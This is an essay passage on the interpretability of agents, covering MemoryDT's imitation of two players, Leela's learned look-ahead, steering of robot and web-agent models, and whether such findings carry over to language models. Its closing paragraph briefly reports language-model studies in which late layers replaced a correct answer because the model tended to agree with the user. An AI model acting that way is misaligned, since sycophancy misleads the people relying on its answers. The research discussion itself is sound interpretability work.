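$$p_a \propto e^{\ell_a / T}$$

If one action's logit is 5 higher than another's, the agent picks it about 148 times as often at temperature 1, but only about 2.7 times as often at temperature 5. Bloom used the higher temperature to include failures and recoveries in the data, since the trained agent otherwise nearly always succeeds.

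PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out, which encourages exploration. Minigrid offers seven actions, but this game needs only three. The network had learned to sometimes take useless actions, such as dropping an object it didn't have, because they barely reduced its reward from the game and earned the bonus. Sampling at temperature 5 then made these actions common in the recordings.

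So a low target return can mean two things at once. Suppose, with invented success rates, that the player at temperature 1 reaches the right object in 95% of its episodes and the player at temperature 5 does so in half of its episodes.

| Player | Episodes | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 8,000 | 7,600 | 400 |
| Temperature 5 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

About 95% of the failures would come from the noisy player, so a network given a target of 0 could do well in training by imitating that player's general behavior, regardless of how it handles the wrong object. A target of 0.9 corresponds to quick successes, which leave little room for useless actions.

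MemoryDT's behaviour fits this. With a target of 0, it spreads probability much more evenly across actions, including useless ones that get none at 0.90. Yet it still turns and walks to the wrong object, so it has also learned a more specific way to fail. Bloom found that pushing the agent off its usual route made it act more like the noisy player, presumably because detours were common only in that player's episodes. He suspected that one attention pattern, in which action tokens attend to earlier actions, might help the network identify which player it was imitating.

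This makes it harder to say what a component does. Suppose a researcher finds a head that responds to a target of 0 and labels it "avoid the matching object". The head might instead signal "this is the noisy player", and both labels would fit nearly all the recordings. The researcher could tell them apart using data in which the noisy player rarely failed, or in which a steady player went to the wrong object on purpose.

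### Imitator and teacher

An explanation of a Decision Transformer describes a network that imitates an agent, and the agent may have worked differently. MemoryDT certainly differs from its teacher in how it remembers the instruction. The teacher carried the instruction forward in a recurrent memory, while MemoryDT looks back at the token for the first state, so an explanation of how MemoryDT remembers the instruction can't also explain how its teacher did. Bloom planned to compare the two networks' action preferences, but there seems to be no published result. Nobody seems to have compared a Decision Transformer's internals with its teacher's either.

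In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023), researchers trained transformers to copy experts that controlled simulated robots. The experts were plain feedforward networks that chose each action from the current state alone. An exact copy would not need earlier states, but the transformers' heads appeared to attend to them. This observation is preliminary and comes from attention maps, which are weak evidence. The same work gives stronger evidence that copies can perform well without closely matching their expert. None of them converged to perfect agreement, even with unlimited data, and among the better performers, the size of the remaining error was a poor guide to how well they walked. Good performance therefore doesn't show that a copy has the expert's policy, let alone that it computes actions the same way.

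Starting weights also affect what a network learns internally. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) compares transformers trained for offline reinforcement learning after starting from a text model, an image model or random weights. The three differed greatly on a standard measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. The recordings constrain an imitator's behavior much more tightly than its internal computation.

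The most detailed comparison of model internals is between two language models. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) studied how GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and DistilGPT2, a 6-layer model trained to match GPT-2's outputs, continue a run of numbers scattered through a text. They found each model's circuit by ablation and path patching, worked out what each important head did, and measured how far the preference for the right number fell without that head.

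| Job of the head | Loss in the teacher | Loss in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Detect repeated elements | 27.83% | No such head |
| Detect the numbers | 33.18% | 87.73% |
| Move them to the final position | 41.64% | 72.83% |
| Work out the next number | 34.94% | 77.57% |

The student kept most of the steps but had no equivalent of one head, and it merged the work of two of the teacher's MLPs into one. It also dropped an MLP that had been pushing the teacher towards the wrong answer. Haskins and Adams saw similar patterns in two other pairs of models. They warn that models with similar outputs can compute them differently. Their clearest example is weaker than it looks, since the two models scored similarly partly because both could barely do the task.

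DistilGPT2 was also smaller than its teacher, so the changes may come from having fewer parts rather than from imitation. It learned from its teacher's full set of probabilities at each step, an advantage that Decision Transformers lack. MemoryDT saw only the single action its teacher picked, so there is less reason to expect its method to match its teacher's.

The student relied heavily on single heads and had few backups, so ablating one head gave a clear result. Self-repair, which hides the role of heads in larger language models, was also less of a problem. An imitator could therefore be easier to reverse-engineer than its teacher because it works differently.

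Imitation can recover a method exactly under the right conditions. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) derives weights that would let a transformer carry out SARSA, a classic rule for updating estimates of how good each action is. Trained transformers converged to those weights, reaching a cosine similarity of 1.000, and one also matched the rule to two decimal places on a task unlike those in its training. But these transformers used simplified linear attention. With the softmax attention that ordinary transformers use, a single head fell short of the teacher it imitated. The encoding also mattered. For a related actor-critic rule, the transformer recovered the exact update when some terms were supplied already computed, but not when it was given the raw quantities needed to compute them.

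Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments. Its strategy relied on storing partial results in its memory tokens, and matched neither of the standard families of strategy (learning values directly or planning with a model of the world). In *Transformers in the Dark* (2026), transformers learned to copy several search algorithms from examples. They generalised well close to those examples but worse over longer ranges. The paper compares only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the transformers learned the algorithms' steps or something else that gives similar answers close to the training examples.

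*Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes adding a second training objective that rewards the student for matching the teacher's relevant circuits, because a student that sees only outputs has to infer how to do the task. This only works if someone has already found the teacher's circuits, so it can't help a researcher who builds a transformer copy because the original agent is too hard to read.

### The comparison with language models

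Bloom answers the worry about imitation by pointing out that language models also imitate, since they learn to predict text that other people wrote. For this reason he called his models "agent simulators". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* draws the same parallel, comparing a recorded episode to a sentence and the desired return to a prompt. Researchers who trace a circuit in a language model don't claim to have found how the people who wrote its training text think, but the circuit is still worth knowing about because people use the model.

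This argument justifies studying Decision Transformers, but it is less help in deciding which kind of agent is easier to explain, because the two explanations cover different things. The account of the Sokoban network explains how an agent that found its own solutions chooses a move. An account of MemoryDT explains how a network reproduces the mixed behaviour of two players. Part of the reason for any particular move lies in those players, which are actor-critic networks and would have to be studied separately.

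A small agent's training data is easier to check than a language model's. MemoryDT was trained on 24,000 episodes from one known network at two known temperatures, so a researcher who finds an odd preference in the agent can check whether it was already in those episodes.

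## Whether findings carry over to online-trained and language-model agents

Joseph Bloom hoped that gridworld agents would teach him something about much larger systems. In his first post, he described Decision Transformers as simulators, small transformers and reinforcement-learning agents at once. He thought that finding circuits in them might help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, he expected an agent that fetches a key to unlock a door to be much easier to understand than ChatGPT trying to start a crypto business. He thought studying small transformers could give mechanistic insight.

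MemoryDT and language models are both transformers that learned by predicting the next item in recorded sequences. If these similarities matter, findings about MemoryDT should carry over to language models better than findings about the maze network or the Sokoban network.

A method such as activation patching carries over if it gives usable results in a new system, while a mechanism carries over if the new system uses the same internal algorithm, so that explaining one agent helps researchers explain another. Methods carry over fairly easily, as Mini and colleagues showed by patching a convolutional network. Bloom's bet fully succeeds only if mechanisms carry over too.

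Bloom and Bailey considered the basic results in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* solid, but were less confident about how those results related to language models. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner doubted that work on such a toy model was interesting for alignment and asked what would change in a less toy-like one.

### A chess network with features of both kinds

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. It combines a neural network with a tree search over possible continuations. Interpretability researchers mostly study the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Most of them use the same version, a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million weights. It has 64 tokens, one for each square, and every token can attend to every other.

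The network doesn't fit neatly on either side of the comparison.

| | Decision Transformer | Leela's network | Actor-critic network trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Transformer | Transformer | Usually convolutional or recurrent |
| A token stands for | A return, a state or an action | A square | Usually no tokens |
| Value output | No | Yes | Yes |
| Takes a target return | Yes | No | No |
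| Learns its moves from | Recorded actions | Recorded results of a search | Its own play and the reward it earns |

During training, the policy output learns to match how often the tree search visited each move, and the value output learns to predict how the game ended. The engine generates these games by playing itself, but this version of the network learned from games that an earlier network had generated. Leela's network therefore learned by prediction from recorded play, as a Decision Transformer does, but the recorded player searched ahead, and the network has an actor and a critic.

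Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the network looks ahead without the tree search. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They dropped the puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve and those that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's move after the opponent's reply.

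For activation patching, they needed pairs of boards whose differences could be detected only by deeper calculation. They made many small random changes to each board, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that had a large effect on the full network's preferred move but a small effect on the smaller network's output. Then they patched one square at a time, at each layer, and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

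Jenner and colleagues found that patching the square where the third move lands, at layer 10, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. Information about a move two turns away therefore affects the current choice.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries that information back from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, against 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

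These results all come from puzzles chosen to require look-ahead, and the effects are weaker when the opponent's reply doesn't land on the square the player has just moved to. Replies that do land there make up 83% of the filtered puzzles but 47% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues didn't describe how the network computes its look-ahead or test whether it compares several lines of play. The post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* calls the term "look-ahead" fuzzy and disputes that the evidence shows an algorithm or a form of reasoning.

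*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes became less accurate for later moves, and the seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Corrupting the squares that one line uses often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one line.

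His results also limit what we can conclude from the head in layer 12. He sorted the three-move puzzles by where the moves land. The head mattered most when the opponent recaptures and the third move lands on another square. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 seemed to matter more. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, no single head had a strong effect. The best-understood part of Leela's look-ahead carries over only weakly between types of puzzle in the same network, so there is little reason to expect a different network to have it.

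### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. They adapted the logit lens to read a full set of move probabilities after every layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favored the winning move but the final output did not.

They collected 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles and repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on them. The results were similar though somewhat weaker, with probes reaching up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The network still looked ahead, but it usually replaced a sacrifice or a check with a quieter move. In 97.0% of cases its value output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it chose, a check that researchers can't run on a Decision Transformer.

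Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They measured how much each layer's preferred moves would improve factors such as the safety of the player's king, and found that late layers increasingly favoured safety. Steering layer 13's activity towards moves that do less to counter the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, and steering with random vectors had a much smaller effect. The best setting solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 that the network had solved without steering.

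On these puzzles, the search that provides the training target put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move when Sandmann and colleagues ran it, so the training objective doesn't explain the network's mistakes. The network probably never saw positions like these in training and applied a heuristic that works in ordinary games. Sandmann and colleagues didn't find out how the network implements that heuristic, and they steered only one network.

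This matters if "easier" means easier to predict. Someone who had found the look-ahead in a forgotten mate-in-two puzzle would have wrongly predicted the mate. Taufeeque and colleagues' account of the Sokoban network is less prone to this error because it traces how the plan leads to the move. But finding a plan with a probe is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

### Which tools worked on Leela

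Patching, ablation and probes all worked on Leela, and researchers can also use them on convolutional networks. Direct logit attribution, the strongest reason to expect transformers to be easier to reverse-engineer, is much less useful for Leela. Leela normalises the residual stream itself after each layer, so the final vector isn't a plain sum of what the layers added. It also computes a move's logit by multiplying a nonlinear function of the piece's starting square by another of its destination square, so a move has no fixed output vector. To adapt the logit lens, Sandmann and colleagues had to zero the later layers' outputs while keeping their normalisation.

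Leela's attention is also harder to work out from the weights. An extra network that takes the whole board as input adjusts each head's attention scores before they are final. A QK circuit like the one that explained head 1 in Bloom's agent would therefore explain only part of a Leela head's attention pattern. Jenner and colleagues avoided the problem by using the observed attention patterns without analyzing how the network computes them.

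Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied a newer method from language-model research to BT4, a stronger Leela network. For each MLP they trained a transcoder, a substitute that reproduces the MLP's output using only a few active features at a time, and they built similar substitutes for the attention layers. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. The MLP features averaged 4.15 and the attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for ordinary MLP neurons.

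Lin and colleagues then traced which features affect which moves. In one position White has a checkmate in one, but the network gives the mating move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They attributed this to features that give too much weight to a defensive need connected with the pawn on g2. This resembles the safety preference that Sandmann and colleagues found, though the evidence comes from a different network and a single position.

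The mechanisms are harder to match up. Nobody seems to have found Leela's look-ahead in a Decision Transformer. The most similar mechanism is in the Sokoban network, which also stores future moves on the squares where they will happen and uses them to choose the current move. But the Sokoban network extends a path one square at a time with small kernels, while an attention head in Leela can copy information across the whole board in one step. The two networks represent similar things even though Leela is a transformer and the Sokoban network is recurrent, so the similarity may come more from playing a board game that rewards planning than from architecture.

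Jenner thought in a blog post about the results that they were interesting scientifically but "only mildly useful for AI safety".

### Robot policies built on language models

A vision-language-action model controls a robot. It starts as a language model that also takes images, then trains on recordings of expert robot control to predict the expert's next action from a camera image and a written instruction. Rarely used vocabulary entries represent the actions. This training is similar to a Decision Transformer's, but it doesn't use the return-to-go and it follows extensive training on text and images.

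Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, borrowed a method that needs no extra training data, which is scarce in robotics. The output of an MLP is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the activity of one neuron:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

The vectors $w_i$ don't depend on the input, so the team could list the vocabulary entries that each one makes more likely. They treated a neuron as a "slow" neuron if its top entries were mostly about slowness. To steer the robot, they selected a cluster of such neurons and held their activity constant while the model ran.

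They first compared a language model, PaliGemma, with the robot model π0, which was built from it. A similar share of neurons in each model had a recognisable theme, and the team estimates that robot training had repurposed fewer than a quarter of the neurons for predicting actions. The test for a theme was loose, since only 4 of a neuron's top 30 entries had to share a pattern, and the team judged ten neurons per layer in each model.

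Researchers steered OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on ten simulated household tasks. The robot's hand moved 27.73% further on average with "fast" neurons switched on than with "slow" ones. The effect ranged from −0.091 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, to 1.419. Because the comparison is between two interventions, it doesn't show how far either one moved the robot from its normal behaviour.

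The team also tested a version of π0 on a real robot arm, after further training on 75 recordings of one task and 120 of another. The recordings varied in how high or how fast the arm moved, but the instructions did not specify either. Switching on "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and switching on "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. "High" and "fast" neurons made little difference, and random neurons had almost no effect. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than switching on neurons.

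To keep conditions equal, the team executed only the unsteered model's actions and recorded what the steered versions would have done at each step. The speed result therefore shows that steering changes the next predicted action, but not that a steered arm would finish the task slowly and safely. Steering worked in only one direction, as it did with the maze network's cheese vector. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal path as high and fast.

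Here some of the content carried over as well as the method. Slowness, a concept learned from text, still affects how the model moves an arm, although its robot training included no explanation of what any action means. But the robot model inherited its weights from the language model, whereas a gridworld Decision Transformer starts from random weights. Shared weights are a far stronger reason to expect two networks to share concepts than the shared architecture and objective that Bloom relied on.

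Nobody has traced how a "slow" neuron changes the choice of action either. Häon and colleagues warn that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks, so one aligned with "up" in one setting may act differently in another. They also note that a cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which use similar words but describe very different robot behavior.

### A language model on live websites

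In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied the usual interpretability tools to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as it carried out tasks on live websites. At each step the prompt listed the actions available on the page, and the model had to choose one. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed. The model often seemed to commit to a sensible strategy, such as searching, that the page didn't support.

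From the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a linear probe predicted these errors with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team then steered the model along a probe's direction. To look for the components responsible, they also amplified some attention heads threefold and halved the output of some MLPs. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported rates, assuming they hold across all the actions.

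| Intervention | Invalid actions fixed | Valid actions broken | Invalid share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 32.6% |
| Steering along the probe's direction | 85% | 7% | about 10% |
| Heads in layer 22, MLPs in layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% | about 31% |
| Heads in layers 22 and 27, same MLPs | 5.9% | 27.6% | about 49% |

Steering is clearly useful, although an action counts as valid if it is on the list, whether or not it helps with the task. Steering explains less than one might conclude from the numbers, because the direction partly encoded the format of the prompt. When the team put the same list in a different text format, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect.

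The search for components had little success. Amplifying single MLPs produced invalid actions, but these were gibberish strings, unlike the plausible buttons the model normally invents. Sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text did not help either, because the features that best separated valid from invalid actions had no obvious connection to the error.

Aghzal and colleagues explain why an agent is harder to study than a model answering fixed prompts. Circuit research usually relies on pairs of inputs that differ in one controlled way, such as a sentence with "key" in place of "keys", whereas two web pages differ in many ways at once. The team tried to build pairs by deleting the model's chosen action from the action list, but this produced an invalid action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs were no longer comparable. The information a decision depends on can also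 come from different parts of the input. Patching showed that the action list mattered far more than the task description, but in about half of the valid steps the agent had already used the same element and could copy it from its own history when the team corrupted the list.

MemoryDT had a mild version of this problem because its repeated target return gave Bloom a confusing patching trace. The web agent's input usually contains repeated information. The gridworld was easy to study largely because Bloom controlled it, and researchers don't have that control over a live website, even though the architecture is the same.

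This is one failure in one fairly small model, and better tools may help. Aghzal and colleagues recommend training sparse autoencoders on agents' own activity instead of ordinary text, much as Lin and colleagues trained their substitutes on chess positions. But no mechanism from a gridworld agent helped explain the web agent. Aghzal and colleagues leave open whether a planning circuit found in a web agent would reappear in an agent that writes code or controls a body.

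### Agents trained by reward

One could argue the opposite of Bloom's bet, that the best guide to the internals of an agent that learned from reward may be other agents that learned from reward, whatever their architecture. Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela to reasoning models, which are language models that write out chains of thought before answering. They describe a reasoning model as guiding a search over possible chains, while training with checkable rewards builds the successful chains back into the model, much as Leela's training builds the results of its search into the network. On this view, the plans inside the Sokoban network are more relevant to a reasoning model than anything MemoryDT does to copy its teacher.

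The maze network supports the same argument, because people who worry about reward-trained agents want to detect learned goals like the mouse's tendency to head for the corner. MemoryDT is a less clear example of the problem, because a user gives it a target with every input and its odd habits may come from the players it imitates.

Leela complicates the argument because its network learned look-ahead by matching recorded search results. Planning can therefore arise from prediction if the recorded player plans. A Decision Transformer trained on a strong Sokoban agent's play might also learn to plan, which would make it a much better model of a planning language model than MemoryDT, whose task requires hardly any planning.

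Most language-model agents are also trained first to predict text, even if they are later trained by reward. Häon and colleagues found that further training of their robot model mainly changed which action tokens its neurons favoured, with only a modest effect on ordinary words. If reward training had similarly shallow effects, most of an agent's internal mechanisms would still come from prediction, which would support Bloom's choice of model. But that robot model learned by imitation, and none of these studies compares a language model's circuits before and after training by reward. VPT, a Minecraft agent that learned from human play and then from reward, would be one candidate for a similar comparison.

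The Sokoban network's kernels can't reappear in a language model, which has no board-shaped maps. A general strategy such as building a plan from both ends while alternatives suppress one another could, though nobody seems to have looked for that one. The closest thing to a shared pattern so far is the late override, in which later layers replace a correct answer held in a middle layer. Sandmann and colleagues point to language-model studies where this happened, in one case because the prompt contained false examples and in another because the model tended to agree with the user. A similar test for a reward-trained language model would be to find a puzzle where its middle layers contain a correct plan and check whether the last few layers replace it.
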